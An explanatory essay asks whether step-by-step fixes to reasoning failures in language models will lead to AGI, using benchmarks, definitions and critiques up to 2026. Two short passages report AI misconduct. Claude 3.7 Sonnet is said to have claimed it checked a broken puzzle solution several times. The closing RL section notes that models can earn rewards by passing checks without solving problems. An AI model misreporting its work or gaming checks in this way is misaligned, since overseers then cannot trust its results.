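# Whether Incremental Fixes to Reasoning Gaps Will Lead to Artificial General Intelligence

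## What the dispute is about: reasoning gaps, general intelligence and three separate questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work at human level. Several companies aim to build one, and in 2026 some researchers and executives declared that it already exists. The dispute is mainly about large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting text. These models solve research problems in mathematics but still fail at tasks that most people find easy. Some observers expect engineers to fix these failures one at a time until nothing important is missing. Others think the failures show that the models lack an ability that piecemeal fixes do not supply, or think that AGI is further off than its builders claim.

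In April 2025, models scored about zero on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the measurement organisation Epoch AI. By summer 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable had reached 90%, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's account. But models did much worse in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 of them on questions about images and video that people answer by intuition. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% right, compared with 93.1% for people. Sample questions in the Russian news report iXBT's *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) include whether a car will fit through the gap between two parked ones and who in a room holds the unspoken authority.

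Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this profile. He wrote in 2024 that knowledge and problem-solving tend to improve together in people from birth to adulthood, but not in models, whose next failure is hard to predict. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* cites his remark alongside a well-known case in which the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that a car needed repair and asked whether to walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they recommended walking.

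A reasoning gap is a kind of task that a model fails even though its other abilities suggest it should succeed. The name fits some cases only loosely. In the test of intuitive vision, iXBT attributes 94% of the errors to perception and only 5% to logic. Anecdotes about gaps also soon go out of date, and many concern free or outdated products. Karpathy made the same point, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, when he said that people who judge AI by a free voice mode and people who program with the best paid models are talking past each other. The newest models have gaps too. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

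### How the models are made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the function produces a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs grammar or arithmetic into the model, which learns whatever helps it predict the next token.

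A toy example shows how well this can work and one way a gap can arise. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model only on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, the sliding-tile game. Each training "sentence" listed the starting board and then a solving algorithm's moves. On 3,000 new boards, the model reproduced the algorithm's exact solution 2,996 times. Memorization cannot explain this result, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

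Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move away from solved, and it failed. It also failed on a board that was already solved, and it gave its wrong opening moves a probability above 97%. The training data explains these failures. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would most likely include none. Researchers call success on tasks unlike the training data out-of-distribution generalization, and the model showed none on the boards a child would find easiest. Commercial models learn from vastly more varied text, so the puzzle shows one way a reasoning gap can arise but doesn't prove that every gap arises this way.

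The next stage of training produces a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Much of this stage consists of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Someone has to supply the check, but nobody has to write out a good solution. According to The Decoder, Karpathy links the jagged profile to this need for a check. In his view, models have improved most in mathematics and code, which have clear right answers, while writing and consulting have no clear score to train against.

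After training, the numbers inside the model normally stay fixed. Engineers then place the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A file of notes can serve as memory.

Scaffolds can greatly improve a model's performance. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked models to count loops in a tangle or trace a rope through its crossings. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the items unaided, while systems that could write and run their own image-analysis code solved 24.7% to 50.6%. Three people averaged 96.1%. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a robotics experiment in which engineers rewrote only the control software around an OpenAI model. The robot then stood bottles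 upright in ten attempts out of ten, up from five.

Results like these make it harder to say what is being measured. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend judging the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate. They concede that, awkwardly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves its scaffold, much as if a person became cleverer when handed a calculator.

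Developers can make repairs at each stage. An incremental fix closes a gap with a change within existing methods, such as more computing power, new training data or tasks, a tool, or a memory store. A breakthrough is a new method or architecture that supplies an ability existing methods cannot practically reach. Much of the dispute is about whether the remaining gaps need a breakthrough.

### What counts as general intelligence

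People who disagree about how close we are to AGI often mean different things by the term. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever a task would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term again in 2001.

Legg later helped to write the most abstract definition in use. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and others and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts. Its environment sends back observations and a reward, a number for how well things are going, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The formal version is a sum over every environment μ that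 a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, V is the total reward it can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more, but "simple" here means having a short program, which has little to do with what people find easy. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula is more an ideal than a test. It defines degrees of intelligence, so anyone who wants to call a system AGI has to add a threshold.

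Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a very high standard for artificial general intelligence. In a January 2026 interview, reproduced in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he asked for a system with "all the cognitive capabilities" that humans can show, and stressed the word "all". The system should be able to come up with a theory like general relativity, or invent a new genre of art as Picasso or Mozart did; solving an open conjecture would not be enough. He also included the physical skill of elite athletes. No single person meets this standard, because it requires matching the best humans in every field at once.

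OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is harder to measure than it sounds because, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out, it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best human at each task, a random one or an average. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects more fundamentally that the definition is not general at all, since economically valuable tasks are only a subset of tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) deliberately leave out economics and use the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as their standard, which they break into ten abilities.

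GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how far these can diverge. The closest test of Legg and Hutter's idea is probably ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 99.9%, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The model therefore appears to pass if the threshold is human level, with two qualifications. Its score fell to 62.7% when the benchmark's standard scaffold replaced a specialised one, and closed puzzle worlds are a narrow sample of all environments.

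The same model also fails the economic definition. Scale Labs lists it at 20.83% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Freelance computer work is only part of paid work, but the "most" in the definition would require more than half. The model fails Hassabis's definition too, even leaving aside the Einstein example, because "all" includes the everyday visual judgements on which it scored 53.6%.

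Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, did a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Economic definitions could not settle it without data on whether AI had replaced workers. One author did all the scoring, so the exact grades deserve little weight, but the Astra example suggests the same conclusion.

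### The exchange in Nature

In February 2026, Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks arguing that AGI has arrived. Their strongest argument is that models should be judged by the same standard as people. We credit one another with general intelligence on the evidence of conversation and solved problems, without looking inside anyone's head, and current models supply more of that evidence than most individuals do. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the three tiers of evidence they use. The lowest is literacy and adequate conversation, the middle is olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues judge that models have met the first two and that few humans meet the third. Further requirements, they say, would exclude people too. Everyone makes confident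 mistakes, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

Their argument is weakest at its starting point, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out that they later dismiss tasks that need a body as an anthropocentric demand. The vision results are a stronger objection, because tracing a rope through a photograph needs no body and nearly everyone can do it.

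Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* that benchmark success is not general intelligence. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is among the best-known critics of language models. Their central point in the longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, is that very different processes can produce the same output. Pigeons have learned to sort photographs by whether they contain people, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody infers from this that pigeons can reason abstractly. When models and people rated the reliability of news sources, their verdicts often agreed, but people withheld judgment where evidence was thin, while the models tended to stay confident.

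This is a good answer to the argument from fairness. An employer can infer a lot about a person from an exam because human abilities are correlated, as Karpathy observed. If a model's abilities are not, the same mark is much weaker evidence of what it can do outside the exam. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin made the related point that a large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right replies, so what we know about how a system works should affect what we infer from its behaviour.

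Other parts of the reply are less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite modest productivity forecasts and the small share of firms that profit from AI, but both depend on how companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do, and some of the studies date from 2023. They also accuse their opponents of redefining AGI and appeal to Legg and Hutter for its original meaning. That definition supports their demand for breadth but not their insistence on the right inner process, because Legg and Hutter say explicitly that their framework leaves open how the agent works.

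GPT-6 Astra renewed the argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on it as perhaps the model that marked the arrival of AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called it meaningful progress but, as Live Science reports, declined to call it AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the model impressive and said the key question was how robust its new ability would prove. Both sides could in principle accept robustness as a test, since it concerns how the model behaves in situations nobody prepared it for.

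### Three questions

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of artificial general intelligence, they could still disagree about whether incremental fixes are enough to reach it, how long it will take, and whether the last stage will be gradual or abrupt. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

In interviews and talks reported by R&D World, Brockman expects AGI within a couple of years. He thinks its abilities will still be jagged, but with a floor that rises to cover almost any intellectual task done on a computer. Marcus calls the problem structural, wants hybrid systems with different parts for different kinds of thinking, and rules out AGI this decade. Brockman therefore expects AGI soon without a breakthrough, while Marcus expects it later and thinks it needs one. It is also possible that AGI needs a breakthrough but arrives soon, or that it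 needs none but arrives later.

Someone could think that existing methods will close every gap and still expect this to take decades. Each gap might need its own training tasks, and these could be slow and expensive to build for messy work such as running a business, where goals are unclear and feedback takes months. Someone else could be sure that a method is missing but expect a research group to find it next year. The expected date also depends on how general intelligence is defined. In an expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median year was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though the two descriptions sound nearly the same.

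Whether the change is abrupt is a separate question. The extreme case is the singularity, a hypothetical transition in which machine intelligence improves so fast that it soon far exceeds human ability. Change can be abrupt without a breakthrough. Brockman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, R&D World's source, about an engineer who could not get OpenAI's models to do low-level systems programming until a new version did it from a design document. He described the progress as "slowly, slowly, slowly, all at once". Steady improvement had made the model good enough to be useful. A breakthrough, however, could take years of engineering before it changed anything outside the laboratory.

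The evidence divides in the same way. FrontierMath scores rose from about zero to 90% in little more than a year, which shows how fast a gap can close when answers are checkable but provides little evidence about work where answers can't be checked. A model's failure to trace a rope reveals a gap today, but doesn't by itself show whether fixing it will take a new architecture or a few thousand more training images of ropes.

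## The argument that simple failures reveal a missing ability

A model may fail at an easy task because nothing in its training resembled it, or because it lacks an ability that would have let it cope anyway. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology on the forum LessWrong, argued in April 2025 that a missing ability is often the better explanation. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), he collected failures that he and others had run into and reasoned from them roughly as follows:

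1. Models fail at simple tasks that they should manage, given everything else they can do. A child in elementary school would succeed at many of them.
2. Developers could easily train a model to do any one of these tasks.
3. The tasks are therefore not too hard for the models. The models have failed to carry over what they learned from all their other training, so the fault is in how they generalize.
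4. An AGI must, by definition, handle situations that nobody prepared it for.

Sotala concludes that current methods won't produce AGI without a breakthrough. He adds that we would learn nothing from a later model passing every test in his essay, because developers might have read the essay and trained the model on those tasks. In a reply to a reader, he explained that he doesn't think transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, are incapable of reaching AGI, but he expects it to take "at least a few breakthroughs more".

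The argument's weak point is its inference that a model cannot generalize because it fails at something easy to train. A model can also fail because it loses track of where things are, or because it has the right method and doesn't use it, and these faults may need different repairs. The essay's cases mix different kinds of failure. When Sotala instructed several versions of Claude and GPT to coach a user and ask exactly one question at a time, they kept asking more than one. In a story he was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, but later in the scene Claude had her touch the object in her pocket. Another user repeatedly beat o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, at tic-tac-toe with the same trap, and o1 then conceded a game it could have won in one move.

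Some examples are debatable. Sotala thought it made no sense for Claude to have two federal agents pose as health inspectors when they could use their own authority. A reader replied that US immigration officers have posed as local police.

### The sliding puzzle

In one case, six named pieces stand on a board of nine squares, and a move slides one piece into an empty square directly above, below or beside it. The task is to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

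| Piece | Start | Target | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | top left | centre | 2 |
| Leaf | top middle | bottom left | 3 |
| Bell | middle left | bottom right | 3 |
| Snake | centre | top left | 2 |
| Star | middle right | top middle | 2 |
| Flower | bottom middle | top right | 3 |

Each move brings one piece at most one square closer to its target, so any solution needs at least as many moves as the sum of the distances, which is 15. One of Sotala's readers found a 15-move solution, so 15 is the minimum. The moves were Bell down, Snake left, Flower right, Star up, Flower up, Bell right twice, Leaf down twice, Leaf left, Sun right, Sun down, Star left, Flower up, Snake up.

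Sotala gave the puzzle to five models in early 2025, and all five broke the rules. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved Snake into an occupied square, and pieces disappeared and reappeared in its diagrams, although it wrote in its reasoning that it had checked the solution several times. When Sotala asked about one impossible move, Claude reworded it, but the move was still impossible. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, but every legal solution has an odd number of moves. This is because a piece needs an odd number of moves if it starts an odd distance from its destination and an even number if it starts an even distance away, and the total for this puzzle is odd.

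Claude did much better when Sotala changed the order of his questions. He first asked how to solve such a puzzle in general, and Claude named a suitable algorithm. When he then gave it the board, it wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution. Sotala considers it common for models to be able to explain how to solve a problem but fail to apply the method unless someone asks about it.

Newer models soon solved the puzzle without the hint. A reader reported that o3 wrote a breadth-first search in Python, a program that examines every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on until it reaches the target. Another reader got the right answer from o4-mini on the day OpenAI released it. When this reader asked for a proof that 15 was the minimum, the model cited a search and missed the much shorter argument from the distances. But Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right search without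 running it and incorrectly answered 23. Sotala was willing to count any correct answer as a success, however the model reached it.

His prediction that developers would quickly close these particular gaps held up well. But the puzzle is weaker evidence for a missing ability than it first appears, because Claude needed only a prompt to use a method it already had.

The reader who found the 15-move solution had tried to work as a model does, by typing text without drawing or copying anything. Another reader objected that seeing the text laid out on a screen was still an advantage. The first reader tried to move Star into an occupied square, forgot an earlier move, and confused the current board with the target. These mistakes looked much like the models' mistakes, but the reader kept noticing them, redrew the board and recovered, while Claude wrote that it had checked its answer.

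### Matching problems to templates

Sotala explains the failures with an idea from Thane Ruthenis, another writer on the future of AI. Ruthenis thinks people build a detailed model of the problem in front of them and adjust it until it fits. According to Ruthenis, language models retrieve the most similar problem from an enormous stock of templates, fill in some details, and solve that problem instead.

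This fits several of Sotala's cases well. Stories rarely try to portray a toddler's inner life accurately, so Claude gave a two- or three-year-old character the thoughts of a child between four and seven. When Sotala asked Claude in a new chat to judge the passage, it gave that age range itself, and it could rewrite the passage convincingly. In another story, set on a planet where most people were centuries old, Claude kept crediting a teenager with decades of experience.

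Ruthenis compares the two methods to colouring in a shape with a pencil and covering it with paper cut-outs. With enough cut-outs you can get as close to the shape as you like, but complicated shapes need far more of them. He accepts that a large enough stock of templates would eventually make models as reliable as people, but he argues that this would take a prohibitive amount of resources. He also suggested that the method might already reach its limit at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. That guess was wrong, as the later scores on research mathematics show. His broader claim about resources could still be right, and it is the one that matters for whether AGI needs a breakthrough.

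The account is vague about what a template is. If a template is close to a stored solution, the evidence is against the account, because the small model that learned the 15 puzzle solved thousands of boards it had never seen. If a template can be as abstract as "write a search program", then choosing a suitable one is also a large part of what skilled people do. Sotala also quotes a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, who trained models on puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The models memorized the training puzzles and struggled with slight variations, but the same training made them better at puzzles they hadn't seen, so they were evidently both memorizing and generalizing.

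The essay *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, from October 2025, develops the same idea under the name "sleepwalking". Its author accepts that any single failure may disappear in the next generation of models but thinks failures of this kind will persist. Every new model still falls for some simple trick riddles that take a person a minute or two, even though models keep getting better at tasks that take people hours. When asked to reflect on its answer, a model often just repeats the mistake. The author gives about 80% to a group of scenarios in which language models never become AGI and any automation of their own development has disappointing results, but warns against taking the exact figure seriously.

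### Apple's harder and harder puzzles

Sotala's cases are anecdotes, and a sceptic can fairly ask how he chose them. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a controlled test, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They wanted problems that they could make harder one step at a time while keeping the rules the same. They also worried that models had already seen the standard mathematics tests in training. People did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models did worse, which suggests that some of the older problems were in the training data.

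They chose four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another using a third, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. The other puzzles involve swapping two groups of checkers, ferrying people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks. Each model made 25 attempts at each size with up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. The main comparison was between similar models with and without long reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

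On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Gary Marcus took this as strong support for his long-standing view that neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training data. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he reports that Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi in less than 80% of attempts with seven discs and almost never with eight. A steady error rate per move would not produce such a sharp drop. Seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255, so a model that solved the seven-disc puzzle 80% of the time should solve the eight-disc puzzle about 64% of the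 time. Claude either made more mistakes per move on the longer puzzle or gave up.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted mostly by Claude Opus, argues that the models stopped before finishing. It raises three objections, some stronger than others.

The first objection is correct. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so the zeros that Shojaee and colleagues recorded for those cases are not evidence that the models lack an ability.

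Lawsen also pointed to limits on output. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the solution with 12 discs but not with 13. The software developer Simon Willison reacted similarly in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He saw the puzzles as a more thorough version of familiar trick questions, made so long that the models run out of tokens. But the solution for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit. He explains this by saying that they choose to stop early. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". That would explain the sharp drop, but one such output doesn't show how often it happened.

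Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he could afford only a few trials. This shows that the models have the algorithm. It is weak evidence that they can reason about unfamiliar problems because, as Marcus notes, programs that solve the puzzle are all over the web.

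Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on the Apple study, told Marcus that the models did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm and asked them only to follow it. This may be the most informative result, because it means the models failed at carrying out the method over hundreds of moves rather than at finding it, whether because they lost track or because they stopped.

This makes the study an awkward fit for Sotala's argument, which concerns tasks that are new to a model. Few puzzles are more familiar than this one. Marcus accepts that many people also fail with eight discs, but answers that an AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable goal, but a higher standard than human-level ability. Some of his readers also got correct solutions from other models. One solved eight discs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another solved nine with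 a chatbot, though only at off-peak times. These single attempts can't replace 25 controlled ones, but they suggest that the point of collapse wasn't the same for every model and prompt.

### Which failures researchers call fundamental

A list of failures is more useful if we know which ones share a cause. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the research and sorts failures into three groups. Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and affect many kinds of task. Application-specific limitations affect one area, such as working out what another person believes. Robustness problems occur when a trivial change, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, changes the model's answer.

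The survey's fundamental group includes these:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Suggested cause | Partial remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Old information interferes with newer updates | Attention spreads too thinly on complex tasks | Step-by-step prompts, training with added interference |
| Reversal curse | A model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A" | Training predicts text in one direction only | Training on reversed text |
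| Combining facts | A model handles two facts separately but not together | Weak planning | Writing out the steps |
| Counting | A model miscounts letters or objects | The way software splits text into tokens and marks positions | Further training, longer reasoning |
| Arithmetic | Long multiplications go wrong in the middle digits | Pattern-matching in place of an algorithm | Worked examples, external tools |
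| Physical common sense | A model misjudges weight, position or force | Learning from text without physical experience | Physics data, simulators |

They also count cognitive biases as fundamental, for example a tendency to stay close to whichever number the question mentions first.

Incremental fixes can still help with failures that are "fundamental" in this sense. The reversal curse is deeply rooted in the training method, and Song and colleagues cite researchers who argue that scale alone can't cure it. The same researchers reduce it by adding reversed text to the training data. Counting failures look harder to fix, and for those Song and colleagues recommend changes to the architecture.

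Most of the evidence is also old. Song and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mainly evaluated models without long reasoning, and they call for new studies of whether reasoning models still have the same problems. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 25.1% on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Many others come from GPT-4, and o3-mini, released in January 2025, is among the newest models in their examples. They do cite a study in which reasoning models still had trouble with counting. The survey is a very useful guide to how models can fail, but it can't show which of these failures remain in the models of late 2026.

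One of its findings does support Sotala, whose argument implies that a fix works only where it is applied. When developers reduce a cognitive bias in one context, it often comes back in another.

### People also generalize poorly

Several of Sotala's readers doubted that people are much better. One said cognitive psychologists have informally concluded that people are bad at transferring what they learn. If researchers teach students a puzzle and then change its names and appearance, the students often seem not to apply the lesson at all. Another reader said most pupils can't apply school subjects in a new setting without explicit prompting. Claude also needed a prompt before it used the algorithm it knew. Sotala thinks the school results reflect teaching more than the brain, but he admits he made a similar mistake when he thought, during a power cut, that he could play a video game.

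This objection seriously weakens the idea that a single failure reveals a missing ability, since by that standard people would lack it too. It is less effective against a comparison of how often people and models fail and whether they notice. Sotala accepted that someone who is bad at mathematics would find it hard to work out the shortest solution to the sliding puzzle. Such a person could still see that a move was illegal once somebody pointed to it.

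### Old failures keep disappearing

The history of such arguments is another reason for caution. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* presented failures at planning, scheduling and new visual puzzles as possible signs that language models can't reason in a fully general way. One of the tests was Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle like the one Apple later used. Four months later its author added an update, because o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had done much better on both the ordinary puzzle and a version with disguised wording. The improvement on the disguised version matters more, because a model that relied on recognizing familiar wording should have gained little there.

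The same author, commenting on Sotala's essay, warned that the trail of past predictions about the limits of language models is "strewn with an unusually large number of skulls". He thinks some of the failures, such as losing track of a game board or becoming inconsistent in a long conversation, are reliability problems that lessen from model to model. It seems harder to him to say whether models can handle truly unfamiliar problems, and he sees reasonable arguments on both sides.

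Sotala answered that he expects models to learn each task that people complain about and then show equally puzzling failures elsewhere. He wasn't predicting that they would never do some particular task. He also reversed the historical argument, saying that every new model had led someone to announce that this one wasn't just applying more sophisticated templates, and that the claim had turned out to be false each time. His critic called this a very fair point.

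Later reports from readers are mixed. In August 2025, GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe in the usual way, but its reasoning version blocked the trap and won. At chess, the newer o4-mini allowed checkmate within six moves, while the older GPT-4o played 24 fairly good moves before it began referring to pieces that weren't on the board. These are single games, so they show little more than that a newer model can be worse at something.

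Sotala's essay gave about a 70% chance that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, because a longer chain of reasoning doesn't help a model that is heading in the wrong direction or can't spot its own errors. Within days, he cut that estimate to 30% at most. A reader had suggested that the failures might be more like optical illusions, which a model could learn to work around if its training gave it feedback on long reasoning. Sotala was doubtful at first, since he had seen no benefit from the thinking mode when writing fiction. Then he decided to consider the question "from an opposite angle", and realized that developers could teach a model to do the same as a general habit. A model could also go through its instructions one by one, or repeatedly check whether it had contradicted anything it wrote earlier.

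That revision matters more than any newly solved puzzle because training a model to check its own work is an incremental fix, and Sotala now thought it could plausibly deal with almost all of his examples. He kept the essay's title, but its case for a breakthrough had become much weaker.

### What could count against the argument

Sotala is right, up to a point, to say in advance that success will prove nothing, though this can look like a trick. A model may have trained on a published puzzle, so solving it no longer shows whether the model understands the problem, just as exam marks don't show whether pupils understand a subject if they have already seen the questions. But someone who discounts the old tests needs to say which new ones would count.

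Sotala's general prediction is too loose to do this alone, because the possible tasks are endless and a determined user can probably always find one that a model fails. He soon had a new example when he asked Claude Opus 4 to check whether a coach's messages kept to a maximum of ten sentences, and it repeatedly reported messages of fewer than ten sentences as violations. An example like this shows that puzzling failures still happen, but not whether they are becoming rare.

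A better test would compare how often models and people fail at simple tasks written after the models finished training. If the models' failure rate fell to the human level and stayed there with each new set of tasks, that would be strong evidence against Sotala's argument. Song and colleagues propose something similar, a permanent collection of failures that they would regularly add to. It would have to deal with a problem that Sotala's critic raised, which is that nobody has a good way to tell what is unfamiliar to a model that has absorbed a large share of human knowledge. The critic recommends generating test problems at random.

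GPT-6 Astra's results suggest what such a comparison might find. Its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle novelty, even though the score depended partly on a specialised scaffold. It is weak at everyday visual judgements, as Sotala would expect, but most of its errors there were in perception, and his argument is about reasoning.

Sotala also named some tests of his own. For example, he would take the possibility of AGI through scaling more seriously if larger models' ability to generalize began improving at its earlier rate again. In April 2025 he thought this progress had stalled, partly because GPT-4.5 had disappointed him. This test is hard to apply because, as one reader argued, some benefits of a larger model appear only after reasoning training, so judging scale without that training is misleading.

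His clearest forecast was that models would keep improving in mathematics, programming and logic, where computers can generate and check endless examples, but would produce little that was new and would not generalize much beyond those fields. The prediction that they would produce little that was new has failed. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). Many larger mathematical results followed.

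The second half has held up better. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* described a senior employee of an AI company who had come to expect AGI later because reasoning training had not carried over from easily checked tasks to harder-to-check ones. Progress then sped up. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists software jobs that take a professional a full day and breakthroughs on famous mathematical puzzles. These are impressive, but they come from the fields where Sotala had expected models to improve.

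Even if he is right about generalization, his opponents can use his second premise against him. If developers can easily train away any particular failure, a model might not need to generalize well, as long as something keeps finding and fixing its failures. One of his readers suggested that the model could do this itself, by learning to recognize its weaknesses and then building its own training tasks.

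## How a reasoning gap is closed, and the argument that no breakthrough is needed

Fixing failures one by one could lead to AGI only if the available fixes work on the failures that matter and someone is willing to pay for them. Some fixes change the model through more pretraining or reinforcement learning. Others leave the model unchanged and give it tools, memory, more time to reason, or a way to check its work.

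### Changing the model

The oldest fix is to train a larger model on more text. This adds knowledge and makes the model more reliable at things it can already do, but it takes much more computing. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the computing therefore lowers the error by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much again.

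Scale also does little for situations that rarely appear in the training data. Another million random boards would do almost nothing for the small 15-puzzle model that failed on nearly finished boards. A few thousand easy boards would probably fix the failure with very little extra training, but someone first has to notice that the data lacks them.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is for problems that a model solves sometimes but not dependably. One widely used version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares a model's attempts with one another:

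1. The model writes a group of G attempts at the same problem.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each attempt gets a score for how far it beats the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r).
4. Training makes every token in an attempt with a positive score more probable, and every token in an attempt with a negative score less probable.

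The core of the update is a direction in which to move the model's numbers:

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the problem, yᵢ is an attempt, and π is the probability the model gives to that attempt. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's numbers that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The full method also limits the size of each update.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training therefore strongly reinforces the rare successes. But if all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The method can make a model succeed reliably at a task only if it already succeeds occasionally. When it never does, developers have to devise easier versions of the task or ways to give credit for partial progress.

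The method also needs many attempts for each problem and gets little feedback on long tasks. Hours of work may end in a single reward, which applies equally to every step, including the bad steps in an attempt that succeeded by luck. An attempt can also earn its reward by passing the check without solving the problem, and training then reinforces that behavior.

### Working around the model's weaknesses

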